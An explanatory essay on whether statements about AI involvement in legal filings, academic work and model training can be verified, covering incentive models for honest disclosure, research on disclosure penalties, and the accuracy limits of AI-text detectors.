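# Can attestations about AI involvement be verified, or only trusted?

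## What people attest to about AI use, and what checking means

Courts, universities and scientific journals increasingly ask people to state what part artificial intelligence played in their work. Governments similarly ask companies that build AI systems how much computing power they used to train a model. In each case, someone who saw none of the work has to decide how much to trust a signed statement about it.

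Suppose a lawyer certifies to a judge that someone checked every citation in a brief and that nobody used AI to write it. The federal court for western North Carolina has required a similar pair of certifications since June 2024, according to a tracker of court orders from the law firm Ropes & Gray. Anyone with access to a legal database can check whether the cited cases exist, but nobody can look up how the lawyer wrote the brief, and a person or a chatbot could have produced the same words.

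An *attestation* is a statement by a person or organisation, usually signed, about a fact that the recipient did not observe. A *disclosure* is an attestation that somebody used AI, often with a description of how. A *certification* is an attestation that a rule penalises if it is false, as court rules do with a lawyer's signed statement. *Verification* means checking a statement against evidence that its maker does not control.

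Standards bodies use some of these words differently, which can mislead. ISO/IEC 17000, the international vocabulary for testing and inspection, as reproduced in Gaia-X's *Attestation*, reserves "attestation" for a statement made after a decision that something has met stated requirements. Certification in that vocabulary comes from a third party, according to IAF's *What is certification?* (2021), a guide from a former association of accreditation bodies. A lawyer who certifies a brief, however, is vouching for their own work, which no outside inspector has checked.

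Disclosure is also separate from permission. In *Mapping the Authorized Boundary*, a study of Australian university rules, Poudyal (2026) points out that a student can declare a use that the rules forbid, and that a university can allow a use but still require students to declare it.

The condition about control is the most important part of the definition of verification. When lawyers for the businessman Mike Lindell filed a brief with invented citations, they told the judge they had filed a rough draft by accident and supplied material to support this. Constangy's *AI hallucinations cause bad trip for lawyers*, a law firm's commentary, uses the emails, earlier versions and metadata to judge whether the apology is credible. Files from the lawyers' own computers are evidence, and forging a consistent set of them takes effort. A copy of the same emails on a mail provider's server would be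 stronger evidence, because the lawyers could not have edited it.

### Four kinds of claim

Most attestations about AI are one of four claims: that somebody used AI, that nobody did, that a human reviewed what the AI produced, or that a quantity such as training compute was below or above some figure. These claims differ a good deal in what traces are left to check and who holds those traces.

A claim that AI was used can be checked against the most evidence. The prompts and answers usually sit in the user's account and on the AI company's servers, and drafts with pasted passages may survive on the user's own machine. A person who admits to using a chatbot can often prove it by producing the conversation. Some judges try to make sure such records exist. Yeary (2026), a survey of court orders, describes a magistrate judge in northern California who tells lawyers to keep records of the passages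 that AI drafted and, to protect confidential material, of every prompt.

The conversation log is much weaker evidence of how a writer used AI than of the fact that they used it. A writer who says "I used it to tidy the grammar" may hand over a log that fits this description and withhold another that contradicts it. Such descriptions are also hard to word. *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production* (2026) splits them into several facets, separating how a text was produced from its traceability, on the grounds that no single scale can capture the differences.

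Not using AI leaves no trace, so a writer who claims it can only offer evidence of ordinary work, such as dated drafts, notes, and a version history in which paragraphs grow a few words at a time. That evidence is equally consistent with the writer having typed out sentences by hand from a chatbot open on a phone. A chat log would refute the claim, but it is in the hands of the writer and the chatbot company, which will not normally show it to a teacher or an editor.

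Human review is mostly mental, though it may leave time sheets, tracked changes or a search history, which the signer's firm or a database company holds. An invented case in a filed brief proves that the review failed or never took place, but a brief with no errors doesn't prove that anyone reviewed it, because the AI may simply have made no mistakes. "Reviewed" can also refer to different amounts of checking. *Cite Checking to Find Hallucinated Cases Deemed Insufficient* (Berman, 2026) describes a Connecticut case, *Barteca Holdings v. Tacobarn Newtown*, in which a lawyer ran every case through a citation service to confirm that it existed but did not adequately check the quotations. The judge sanctioned him even though he had checked the brief in one sense.

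Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP, for floating-point operations) that went into training a model. It leaves records in job logs, cloud bills and electricity meters. The developer holds most of these, and a cloud company or a utility may hold others. The finished model allows a partial check. For the usual kind of language model, engineers estimate training compute with a rule of thumb:

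C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters, the model's adjustable numbers, and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, that the model processed in training. A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Anyone with the model file can count N, but D is not in the file, and a developer who understates D by half understates the compute by half.

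It is harder for a developer to show that training used less than a given amount of computation than to show that it used more. Showing that it used more only takes enough recorded computation, but showing that it used less means convincing the recipient that no other computation took place anywhere, such as in an earlier run or a second data centre. Chips can help with some of this by signing reports about the software they run. Engineers call this remote attestation, which is different from a person's word.

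### Product and history

Anyone who has a brief can check whether the cases it cites exist, but the brief may not show how it was written. A federal judge in North Carolina faced this problem in August 2026 in *Smith v. Polk Co.*, another of the cases that Berman covers. The court could see that quotations in the filings were fabricated. The lawyer accepted responsibility but insisted that AI had not produced them, and she did not name the AI program that she had built into her practice. The judge wrote that how the quotations got there "remains a mystery".

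Judges can hold lawyers responsible for a filing without deciding how it was made. In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), the court held a former government lawyer accountable for the authorities in his brief "regardless of how they came to appear" there. That is probably enough for a reader who only needs the law to be right, since a fake case does the same harm whoever invented it. But Yeary argues that where a court requires disclosure, what lawyers say about how they made a filing may matter as much as its contents, because their opponents can probe and attack those statements.

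Outside the courtroom, how something was made is often all that matters. A university sets an essay on the causes of the First World War to find out whether the student can write one, and a perfect essay from a chatbot is no evidence of that. Regulators who ask about training compute want the figure because it is a rough guide to what a model might be able to do, and they cannot work it out from the model's answers.

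### Correctness and completeness

The International Atomic Energy Agency checks what states report about their nuclear material and must verify that each declaration is both correct and complete (IAEA, 2013). A declaration is correct if everything in it is true, and complete if it leaves nothing out. Inspectors can test correctness by going to a declared store and measuring what is there. To check completeness, they have to satisfy themselves that no undeclared store exists anywhere in the country.

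According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, where the IAEA is still working on that, it concludes only that the *declared* material remained in peaceful use. The IAEA acknowledges elsewhere that inspectors generally cannot deal effectively with completeness unless the state co-operates closely.

A student's statement that "I used ChatGPT for the outline" is correct if ChatGPT did help with the outline, but complete only if AI helped with nothing else. The statement "I did not use AI" names no specific use to check, so it can only be tested for completeness. Non-use is the hardest claim to confirm because it covers every tool, every device and every hour of the work. One forgotten exchange makes it false, and checking only part of the work can't confirm it. A claim that training compute stayed below a figure has the same weakness, since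 it too depends on what the declaration leaves out.

A claim that no AI was used also covers everyone else who worked on the text. In *Doe v. University of North Carolina System*, a lawyer asked two other attorneys, experts in the legal issues, who had volunteered to review his brief. They sent him several paragraphs of argument with quotations, which he added, and the quotations turned out to be hallucinations, meaning that an AI system had made them up. He later wrote that he had certified that he did not use AI to write the brief, "which was true". The judge disagreed about what he had signed, in an order that Reason's *Lawyers' Bar Journal Article Discussing Their AI-Hallucination Errors Doesn't Entirely Satisfy Judge* reproduces. The certification also covered the research and the accuracy of every citation, so it was false. If the lawyer was telling the truth, he knew that he hadn't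 used AI himself but didn't know whether the other attorneys had. In Colorado, the federal judge Wang (2025), in *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence ("AI") in Court Filings*, tries to address this by requiring a signature from everyone who helped to draft a filing. That adds people who know part of the text's history, though each of them is still only giving their word.

Someone who controls the whole setting and watches the work from beginning to end can confirm with some confidence that AI was not used. An invigilator can do this in an exam hall with paper, pens and no phones, but nobody can do it for a brief that has already been written.

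### Where "use" begins

Even a person with a perfect memory and no wish to deceive can answer wrongly, because "use" has no agreed edge.

Older spelling checkers compared words with a dictionary. Newer writing assistants can rework a whole sentence with a language model, and the user may get either kind of help by clicking on a similar underlined word. Grossman, Grimm and Brown (2023), in *Is Disclosure and Certification of the Use of Generative AI Really Necessary?*, asked whether a lawyer who edits a brief with the writing tool Grammarly has to report it, and predicted that most search engines and word processors would soon contain language models.

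Courts have not settled what counts as AI. The Illinois 19th Judicial Circuit Court's *Standing Order Regarding the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Litigation* (2025) defines AI to include machine-based systems that generate "recommendations", which arguably covers a spelling checker. Judge Michael Newman of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Ohio bans AI but exempts Microsoft's office programs, including Word. He wrote that exemption in 2023, and Microsoft now sells Word with a built-in assistant that generates text.

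Google puts a machine-written summary above the ordinary results for many queries, so a user may get AI output without asking for it. Two judges on the same federal court in northern Ohio treat this differently. Boyko, in *Court's Standing Order on the Use of Generative AI*, exempts information from Google and Bing from his ban. Greenberg, in *Order on the Use of Generative AI and Shadow Counsel*, expressly bans the AI summaries that those search engines display. On a natural reading, a lawyer who relies on one of these summaries for a date has complied with Boyko's order but violated Greenberg's. UNC Law Library's *Judicial Guidance on the Use of GenAI in Court* (2026) notes that the legal databases Lexis and Westlaw have also used AI to order search results for decades, so lawyers may be using it without knowing.

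A coding assistant blurs a different line. It sits in a programmer's editor and offers to finish each line of code. Suppose a scientist accepts a few dozen of these suggestions in the script that draws the charts for a paper. Did AI help to write the paper? Fang, Wen and Lee (2026), in *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?*, describe AI involvement with four factors, each a matter of degree:

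- replaceability, or how far the writer could have produced the work without AI
- effortfulness, or how much work the writer put in
- intentionality, or how deliberately the writer steered the AI towards a plan
- directness, or how much of the AI's output went into the final text as it stood

The AI's suggestions went into the scientist's script unchanged, so it was heavily involved if judged by directness. But the scientist would have typed much the same thing without it, so it hardly mattered if judged by replaceability. A yes-or-no box can't record both judgments. Fang and colleagues also suggest that writers may come to see AI as part of the infrastructure, and people are unlikely to report a tool they no longer notice.

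One way to decide what a question about AI use covers is to ask what it is for. In a 2025 case that Ropes & Gray summarise, people without a lawyer had used AI to translate parts of their motion, and the other side asked the judge to strike it because they had filed no AI certification. The judge refused because the certification existed to protect the court from fictitious citations. That seems right, but it leaves signers to guess what the form is for. If someone certifies work as AI-free and it shows traces of AI, the person may have lied or may only have been answering a badly worded question.

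### False alarms and misses

A check can produce false positives and false negatives. A detector, which is software that estimates from a finished text whether AI wrote it, gives a false positive if it flags an essay that a student wrote unaided, and a false negative if it passes an essay that a chatbot wrote. Other checks can make the same two errors. For example, a citation checker can flag a real case that is missing from its database, or pass an invented one whose number happens to match a real case.

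The false-positive rate is the share of human-written texts that a detector wrongly flags. If a detector flags 4 of 200 human-written essays, its false-positive rate is 2 percent. A teacher cannot tell from this rate alone how likely it is that a flagged student used AI. For example, if nobody in a class used AI, every flagged student is innocent, however low the rate is.

Many detectors produce a score, and somebody has to choose the score at which a text counts as suspect. A higher threshold means fewer honest students are accused, but more machine-written essays go undetected. The choice depends on what happens after a flag. A teacher who only plans to talk quietly with the student can accept more false alarms than a panel that can expel. The number of false alarms also depends on what counts as "use". If a student writes an essay and then lets a writing assistant rework half the sentences,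 a flag is a false alarm if the rules allow such editing and correct if they forbid it.

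## When a signed statement carries information

When nobody can check a statement, its worth depends on what its maker stood to lose by telling the truth. Suppose a freelance writer used a chatbot to draft an article, and the editor asks whether AI was involved. Admitting it has a cost, c, because the editor may pay less or stop commissioning the writer. A denial avoids that cost, but there is some chance, p, that somebody exposes the lie, and the writer then pays a penalty, F. On average, exposure costs a liar p × F. Most people also dislike lying even when they expect to get away with it, and m stands for that discomfort. A writer who used AI therefore admits it when

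c < pF + m

Suppose an admission would cost the writer $400 in lost work, being caught lying would cost $10,000, and lying feels about as bad as losing $50. The writer then tells the truth if p, the chance of being caught, is above 3.5 percent. Few people do this calculation explicitly, but a rule can raise or lower every term in it.

Writers' honesty depends on what they believe p, their chance of being caught, to be. An editor who buys a better detector without telling writers will catch more lies but won't make anyone more honest, at least until writers hear about it. Writers can also overestimate p. *AI Disclosure with DAISY* (Ahmetoglu, Constantinides and Cox, 2026) cites research in which students overestimated how well their teachers could spot AI-generated work. Some of those students may be admitting to AI use because they fear being caught, even though their teachers would be unlikely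 to detect it.

### What court, journal and school rules change

A court's certification rule mostly raises F, because a judge can punish the false signature as well as any false citation. It does little to raise p for a lawyer who used AI carefully, since a brief with sound citations gives nobody a reason to investigate. The magistrate judge in northern California raises p by telling lawyers to keep their prompts, provided that someone can later demand to see them. A ban discourages honesty by raising c. Judge Boyko in Ohio forbids AI, so a lawyer who discloses using it admits to breaking a court order, whereas disclosure in a court that permits AI only gives the other side something to attack.

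Schools can make c higher still. Students may declare a use that the rules forbid, as Poudyal points out, and an honest answer can then bring the penalty for cheating. If lying about it brings no larger penalty, then c = F, and pF can't exceed c however good the school's checks are. Only m is left to make the student own up. A school can avoid this by punishing a declared offence much more lightly than a hidden one. It can also try to raise m by asking for a pledge, and experiments give some support to the idea that oaths do this.

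The machine-learning conference ICLR used to ask for a statement on AI use, but from 2027 it requires a section on it in every submission (Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues, 2026, *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*). An author who wants to hide AI use can no longer just leave the subject out and has to write something untrue, which probably raises m. Leysen and colleagues read the statements in 160 ICLR 2027 papers and found none that reported no AI use.

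Vague rules lower the right-hand side of the inequality. Mohapatra and Pruthi (2026), in *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, found disclosure policies at 35 of 65 leading computer science conferences. Most of these policies borrow from four professional societies, none of which specifies what details a statement must include. An author can sincerely believe that a borderline use of AI doesn't count, and an editor would struggle to prove otherwise.

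If the check makes mistakes, a heavy penalty can also lead people who never used AI to say they did. Let q be the chance that a check wrongly flags such a person. They face an expected penalty of qF for a truthful "no", and do better to sign a false admission if c + m is less than qF. When admitting to a grammar tool has no consequences, a false admission is an easy way to avoid that risk. Mohapatra and Pruthi found that authors most often disclose polishing text and editing code, though the 109 researchers they surveyed thought disclosure less necessary for these tasks than for research design. Authors may be admitting to whatever has the lowest c.

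Hardly anyone knows p for AI use. Tax authorities can estimate theirs from audits, but an essay leaves nothing comparable to a bank record.

### What a denial is worth

Let u be the share of people who used AI and h the share of those users who admit it. If nobody falsely claims to have used AI, the chance that someone who answers "no" did use it is

u(1 − h) / (u(1 − h) + 1 − u)

In a group of 1,000 people with u = 30 percent, 300 used AI. If h = 25 percent, 75 of them say so and 225 deny it. The 700 who didn't use AI also say "no", so 225 of the 925 denials, or about 24 percent, are false. The chance that a given person used AI was 30 percent before they answered, so a denial barely lowers it. If h = 90 percent, only 30 of 730 denials are false, or about 4 percent.

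Put in terms of odds, a denial multiplies the odds that a person used AI by 1 − h. If AI use was common to begin with, even a fairly honest group produces denials that a reader can't rely on:

| Share who used AI (u) | Chance a "no" is false if h = 0 | if h = 25% | if h = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 24% | 4% |
| 80% | 80% | 75% | 29% |

Researchers may be nearer the lower row. Ahmetoglu and colleagues cite a 2024 survey of 816 researchers in which 81 percent had used AI for some part of their research, though that does not mean they used it on any particular paper. If u were 80 percent, h would have to be almost 99 percent for fewer than one denial in twenty to be false.

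The inequality determines h, because c differs from one person to the next. Suppose the freelancers at a magazine all face F = $10,000 and m = $50, while their costs of admitting AI use are spread evenly between nothing and $1,000. If p is 2 percent, the right-hand side is $250, and the quarter of users with a lower c admit it. If p is 8.5 percent, the right-hand side is $900, and nine in ten admit it. With u = 30 percent, these are the two cases worked out above, so a rise of 6.5 percentage points in the chance of exposure cuts the share of denials that are false from 24 percent to 4 percent.

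The remaining liars are the people with the highest c, who probably include many whose work the AI mostly wrote. Discomfort, m, may also be lowest for these uses, which are the ones readers most want to hear about. Fang and colleagues gave 727 people short descriptions of writing situations and asked whether the writer needed to disclose. When the writer let the AI take the lead, readers thought disclosure more necessary, but people answering as the writer thought it less necessary.

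Some false denials are honest mistakes. Ahmetoglu and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants wrote and generated ideas alone, with AI, or with a mixture of the two. A week later, they often misremembered which ideas and sentences had been their own, and they did worst on the mixed work. A penalty can't make people admit what they don't remember. If 5 percent of users have forgotten that they used AI and all the others admit it, a denial is false about 2 percent of the time at u = 30 percent and about 17 percent of the time at u = 80 percent.

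Better forms may help a little. DAISY, a tool built by Ahmetoglu and colleagues, asks authors about each stage of their research and then drafts a statement. In a study of 31 academic authors, statements drafted with DAISY met more of the researchers' criteria for completeness than statements written without it, and the authors felt no less comfortable about disclosing. A form like this can remind people of uses they had forgotten, but the study could not show whether authors who meant to hide something still did.

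### When silence gives a person away

Economists have a theory in which nobody needs to force a disclosure. Sanford Grossman, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981), and Paul Milgrom, in *Good News and Bad News* (1981), considered sellers who know the quality of their goods and can either prove it or say nothing, but can't forge the proof.

In a simple example, five writers have articles that are 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 percent AI-written, and an editor pays more for human work. Each writer can prove the true figure for free. If all five stay silent, the editor assumes each article is at the average, 50 percent. The writer at 0 percent is better off proving it, which raises the average for the four silent writers to 62.5 percent. The writer at 25 percent is now better off giving proof too, which raises the average for the rest to 75. The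 writer at 50 percent then gives proof, followed by the writer at 75, in a process economists call unravelling. Only the writer at 100 percent stays silent, and the editor can infer that figure from the silence.

The argument works only if people can prove good news, and a writer who never used a chatbot can't. The available proof, such as a chat log, mostly shows that a person did use AI, and users have no reason to volunteer it if the editor can't tell their silence from an honest writer's. Ronald Dye, in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985), showed that unravelling can stop even when proof exists, because people with bad news can hide among those who have nothing to show. A student who used AI can pass for one who wrote an essay by hand and threw away the notes. A school therefore can't fairly treat silence as guilt unless honest students have a practical way to record their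 work and know beforehand that they should.

The other extreme is what economists call cheap talk, a message that is free to send and that nobody can check. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), showed that such messages can still carry some information if the sender and receiver want nearly the same thing. In their best-known example, the truth is a number equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The receiver wants to guess it, and the sender wants the guess to be too high by a fixed amount, b.

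Suppose a writer reports the human share of an article and wants the editor's guess to be higher than the true share by b = 0.1. The writer can't credibly report an exact share, because the editor would expect exaggeration and discount it. But the writer can credibly send one of two rough messages, such as "mostly AI" for shares below 0.3 and "substantially mine" for shares above it. The editor then guesses 0.15 or 0.65. A writer at exactly 0.3 wants a guess of 0.4, which is equally far from both, so writers below 0.3 prefer the lower guess and writers above 0.3 prefer the higher one. Once b reaches 0.25, no message carries any information.

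Most people asked whether they used AI on graded or paid work want a "no" to be believed whatever the truth is, which puts them well beyond that limit. In the inequality, pure cheap talk means that p and m are both zero. Nobody with a positive c then admits anything, h is zero, and the reader learns nothing from a denial. A signed attestation is more informative than cheap talk only to the extent that signing brings a real chance of exposure or a real reluctance to lie.

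### What it costs to admit AI use

The best-known evidence on c comes from 13 experiments by Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona, with more than 5,000 participants in total. In every experiment, people who disclosed AI use were trusted less. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) reports that students trusted a professor 16 percent less after learning that the professor graded with AI, investors trusted firms 18 percent less when their advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20 percent less. Softer wording, such as saying that AI had only proofread the text or that a human had reviewed the output, did not remove the loss.

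People lost even more trust when a third party exposed their AI use than when they admitted it themselves. In their summary, University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (2025), the researchers suggest that being upfront may therefore be the better policy. That depends on p, the chance of exposure. If exposure loses someone twice as much trust as an admission, and lying causes them no discomfort, they are better off being honest only if they expect exposure more than half the time. The researchers add that the threat of exposure can motivate people to comply with a mandatory policy if the organisation enforces it strictly.

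Honestly admitting to AI use can reduce other people's trust. To explore why, Schilke and Reimann, in *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), asked 130 Americans to imagine an acquaintance in human resources telling them that she had started to screen job applicants with ChatGPT. Of these, 76 thought something about this was inappropriate. They complained that it was not common practice, that she was "taking the easy route" and that it seemed insincere. A further experiment supported the explanation that disclosure made the person's way of working look unusual, which made the person seem less committed and less authentic, and this lowered trust.

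If that is right, c should shrink as AI becomes ordinary, because the chain begins with AI use looking unusual. The penalties measured in experiments published in 2025 may already overstate c in some workplaces. But Reimann told Ober that even frequent users who knew AI well trusted disclosers less, so familiarity alone may not be enough to shrink c.

AI systems now read some disclosures too, and Leysen and colleagues measured how the disclosures affect the ratings these systems give. They took 150 papers submitted to ICLR 2027 and changed only the AI-use section, which could report no AI use, writing help, AI-written code, help with the research, an AI agent that planned and ran the experiments, or an AI that did everything. Six AI reviewers then produced 23,652 reviews. Disclosing writing help, AI-written code or help with the research did not significantly change any reviewer's ratings,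 compared with stating no AI use in the same paper. The average differences ran from −0.07 to +0.13 on a ten-point scale.

The statement about an AI agent significantly lowered ratings from three of the six models. Gemini 4 Argon rated papers 0.48 points lower when asked for a rating alone, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rated them 0.19 lower. For Jev, a model that returns probabilities instead of text, the most likely rating fell by 0.11. All six models rated papers lower, by 0.22 to 4.12 points, when the statement said that AI had done all the work.

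Leysen and colleagues also simulated a conference in which one AI reviewer decides and the best 27.4 percent of papers get in. For the reviewers with a significant penalty, the share of accepted papers that lost their place was 8 to 18 percentage points higher with the agent statement than after a second review with the statement unchanged. This measures c in lost acceptances, which authors care about. An author who expects to get a paper in, would lose the place if caught lying and doesn't mind lying has reason to admit agentic work only if p is above roughly those figures. Real conferences use several reviewers, and the test statement was blunter than most real ones, which tend to say that AI "assisted" or "helped". Authors who choose such words lower their own c without writing anything false.

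A conference could reduce c directly by collecting the statements but not showing them to AI reviewers, as Leysen and colleagues suggest. One objection is that a reviewer who can't rerun the experiments has good reason to want to know that an AI agent ran them. Leysen and colleagues reply that a reviewer with doubts should examine the code and data more closely, not lower the mark because of the disclosure. That is persuasive when the reviewer can do so. Otherwise, some of c comes from readers using information they asked for, and hiding the statement to protect honest authors also hides it from people who might have judged the work better with it.

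The clearest contrary finding comes from *LLM or Human?*, in which Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) showed 69 readers with machine-learning expertise scientific abstracts written by people, written by a language model, or edited by one. Half the readers knew which was which, and the others had to guess. The guessers were right in 35 of 98 cases, about what chance would give. On a scale from −2 to +2, the informed readers trusted human abstracts more than the guessers did (0.78 against 0.38), and AI-edited ones too (0.83 against 0.28). For abstracts written entirely by AI, trust barely changed, from 0.51 to 0.54. Guessers looked for signs of a chatbot, while informed readers paid more attention to the results.

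The guessers in Akpinar and colleagues' study were suspicious partly because the researchers had asked them to guess, which weakens the conclusion that disclosure allays suspicion. The labels also came from the researchers, not from authors disclosing their own AI use. Someone deciding whether to lie would learn more by comparing the abstracts that readers believed were human with those they knew were not. Informed readers trusted edited abstracts about as much as human ones, and fully AI-written abstracts about a quarter of a point less. These figures are rough because there were so few readers, but as with the AI reviewers, most of the penalty fell on work that AI did by itself. Schilke and Reimann's participants penalized even proofreading, perhaps because they were judging a person rather than a text.

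Evidence from news readers is also mixed. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) compared no disclosure, a one-line disclosure and a detailed one among 40 participants reading political and lifestyle stories. Not every disclosure lowered trust, but readers' wish for more transparency conflicted with their trust in AI-assisted news.

### Concealment at work

It is easier to ask people how often they hide AI use than to observe it. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025 for *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, a project partly funded by the accounting firm KPMG. The questions about work went only to employees, who numbered more than 32,000 according to Melbourne Business School's *Media and Events*. Over half of employees said they had avoided revealing when they used AI and had presented AI-generated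 content as their own, according to the school's *Key findings on AI at work and in education*.

This does not mean that h is below a half. The employees reported whether they had ever concealed AI use, not how often, and keeping quiet is easier than signing a false "no". Only two in five said their employer had a policy or guidance on generative AI, so many had probably never faced a direct question, let alone a penalty for answering it falsely. The survey comes closer to showing what people do when pF is near zero.

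It also suggests how an organisation could estimate h. Workers who had hidden AI use from their managers told the researchers about it, presumably because admitting it in a survey carried almost no risk. A university could ask students anonymously whether they had used AI on an assignment and compare the answers with their signed declarations. If 60 percent said yes anonymously but only 15 percent declared it, h would be about a quarter. Of every 1,000 students, 850 would have signed a denial, and about 450 of those denials would be false.

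## What AI-text detectors can establish

An editor who doubts a writer's denial of AI use and has only the article can run it through a detector. This takes seconds and doesn't require the writer's help, so it seems like an easy way to raise p, the chance that a false denial is discovered. The reliability of a flag depends on the detector's error rates and on the share of submissions that contain AI text.

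### How a detector scores a text

Some detectors measure how predictable a text is. A language model gives a probability to every word that might come next. The detector runs the finished text through such a model and notes the probability of each word that did come next. The usual summary is the perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ log pᵢ)

Here n is the number of words and pᵢ is the probability of the i-th word. If the model gives every word a probability of one in ten, the perplexity is 10. Chatbots tend to pick probable words, so these detectors treat low perplexity as a sign of AI. The commercial detector GPTZero relies on perplexity and how much it varies across the text, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tested three detectors in 2026.

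Other detectors are classifiers, which learn from examples. *SnapJudge* (Huang, Pruthi and Dhingra, 2026) describes one for mathematical papers. Huang and colleagues took papers from before ChatGPT, cut a passage from each, and had one of 15 language models write the missing passage after reading the rest. The two versions share a subject and a place in the argument, so most of the remaining differences come from whether a human or a model wrote them. The team trained a model on about 60,000 such pairs to estimate the probability that a passage came from AI. They then ran it on some 350,000 human passages and set the threshold at the score that only one in a thousand of them exceeded.

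At that setting, the classifier caught 92 percent of proofs and 93 percent of ordinary prose from the newest models in the test. Pangram 4, the strongest commercial detector in the test, caught only 32 percent of such proofs at its standard setting. This doesn't contradict the figures published by Pangram's maker, which had left mathematical prompts out of its own evaluation. But it does mean that a detector's error rate may be very different on kinds of text it wasn't tested on.

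### One document or a whole collection

A journal may want to know how much AI text it receives without needing to know which papers contain it. That is an easier problem. Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, tackled it for peer reviews, the reports that researchers write on each other's papers, in four steps:

1. They collected reviews from before ChatGPT and had a language model review papers from the same period.
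2. For each adjective, they counted the share of human sentences and the share of AI sentences that contain it. These shares give P(x), the probability of the adjectives in sentence x if a person wrote it, and Q(x), the probability if AI did.
3. If a fraction α of the sentences in a new collection comes from AI, sentence x turns up with probability (1 − α)P(x) + αQ(x).
4. They chose the α that makes the whole collection most probable, which means maximising Σ log[(1 − α)P(xᵢ) + αQ(xᵢ)].

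The share of AI text in a collection can be estimated from the frequency of a single word. Suppose "meticulous" appears in 1 of every 1,000 human sentences and 35 of every 1,000 AI sentences. If it appears in 4.4 of every 1,000 sentences in a new collection, about 10 percent of the collection is AI text, because 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 35 = 4.4. But the word is a poor guide to any one sentence, because it is missing from 965 of every 1,000 AI sentences, and people wrote roughly a fifth of the sentences in the collection that contain it.

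Liang and colleagues tested the method on mixtures whose AI share they knew, and its estimates were within 2.4 percentage points of the true share. Estimates from the best detector that judged texts one by one were off by as much as 11.2 points. The method's estimates barely changed when ChatGPT only proofread human reviews. The method assumes that the AI text in the collection resembles the AI text in step 1, so it needs new examples as people switch to models that tend to use different words.

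### How many flags are right

An editor with one flagged article needs to know how likely the flag is to be right. Suppose a detector catches 80 percent of AI texts, and someone runs 10,000 texts through it. The table compares a favourable case with an unfavourable one.

| | 20% AI text, 0.2% false positives | 2% AI text, 2% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| AI texts flagged | 1,600 of 2,000 | 160 of 200 |
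| Human texts flagged | 16 of 8,000 | 196 of 9,800 |
| Share of flags that are right | 99% | 45% |
| AI texts among those not flagged | 400 of 8,384 (5%) | 40 of 9,644 (0.4%) |

A flag multiplies the odds that a text came from AI by the detection rate divided by the false-positive rate, which is 400 in the first case and 40 in the second. A signed denial multiplies the same odds by 1 − h. If a quarter of AI users admit using it (h = 0.25), a denial lowers the chance that a flag is right only from 99 to just under 99 percent in the first case, and from 45 to 38 percent in the second. This assumes that detectors catch AI text from people who lie about using AI as often as they catch it from people who admit it.

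Many detectors display a figure such as "98% AI". Schnell (2026) points out in *Who Wrote This?* that this may be a rescaled score, a percentile or the share of sentences that look machine-written, rather than the probability that the flag is right. Even a true probability depends on an assumed share of AI text. If a detector's maker calibrated it on equal numbers of human and AI texts, its probabilities will be too high in a class where hardly anyone uses AI.

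Requiring two detectors to agree can make a flag much more reliable. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) reports on 1.77 million English web pages from before 2022 that two detectors had scored. Both flagged 5,278 of them, close to the 5,422 expected if their mistakes were unrelated. If two detectors make unrelated mistakes and each has a 2 percent false positive rate, both would wrongly flag about 4 of the 9,800 human texts in the second column. Both would correctly flag at least 128 of the 200 AI texts if the texts they missed were also unrelated, so about 97 percent of joint flags would be right. On some kinds of writing, however, detectors make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence.

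Researchers can also use known error rates to correct the number of texts flagged across a collection. In *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature*, Wolfrath, Patel and colleagues (2026) found that a detector flagged up to 2.2 percent of a medical journal's monthly articles before AI writing became popular. That rate suggests roughly how many later flags are false.

### The theoretical limit and the reply to it

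Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) showed in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* that whether a better detector could eliminate the errors depends on the texts as well as the software. Their result uses the total variation distance (TV) between human and AI writing, which is the largest difference, across all possible sets of texts, between how often AI writing and human writing fall into the same set. TV is 0 if the two kinds of writing are statistically identical, and 1 if no text could come from both.

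The texts that a detector flags are one such set, so for any detector

detection rate ≤ false-positive rate + TV

If TV is 0.1, a detector that flags 1 percent of human texts can catch at most 11 percent of AI texts. Taking all possible thresholds together gives a limit on the AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random AI text above a random human one:

AUROC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2

If the total variation distance between human and AI text is 0.1, a detector's AUROC can be at most about 0.6, while guessing gives 0.5. Sadasivan and colleagues also offered some evidence that this distance may shrink as language models improve.

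Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, accept the inequality but reply that TV grows with the amount of text. A coin that lands heads 55 percent of the time is nearly impossible to tell from a fair one after one toss, but easy to tell apart after a few thousand. Similarly, TV between collections of n independent samples approaches 1 exponentially fast as n grows. The number of samples needed for a given accuracy is proportional to 1/TV², where TV is the distance between single samples, so if that distance is halved, four times as many samples are needed.

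Both results are correct, and which matters more depends on how much writing there is to examine. Someone who suspects a social media account is a bot can collect hundreds of posts, but a teacher usually has one essay. A longer essay gives more evidence, but its sentences are not independent samples, and the student may have written only some of them.

Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, adds that a teacher generally doesn't know how a particular student writes. A detector has to work for everyone in the class, including the students whose natural style is closest to a chatbot's. Garland argues that to catch much AI text, a single check of a finished text must therefore falsely accuse some of these students, and that better software can't prevent this. The argument establishes that there is a minimum rate of false accusations, but measuring that rate takes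 experiments.

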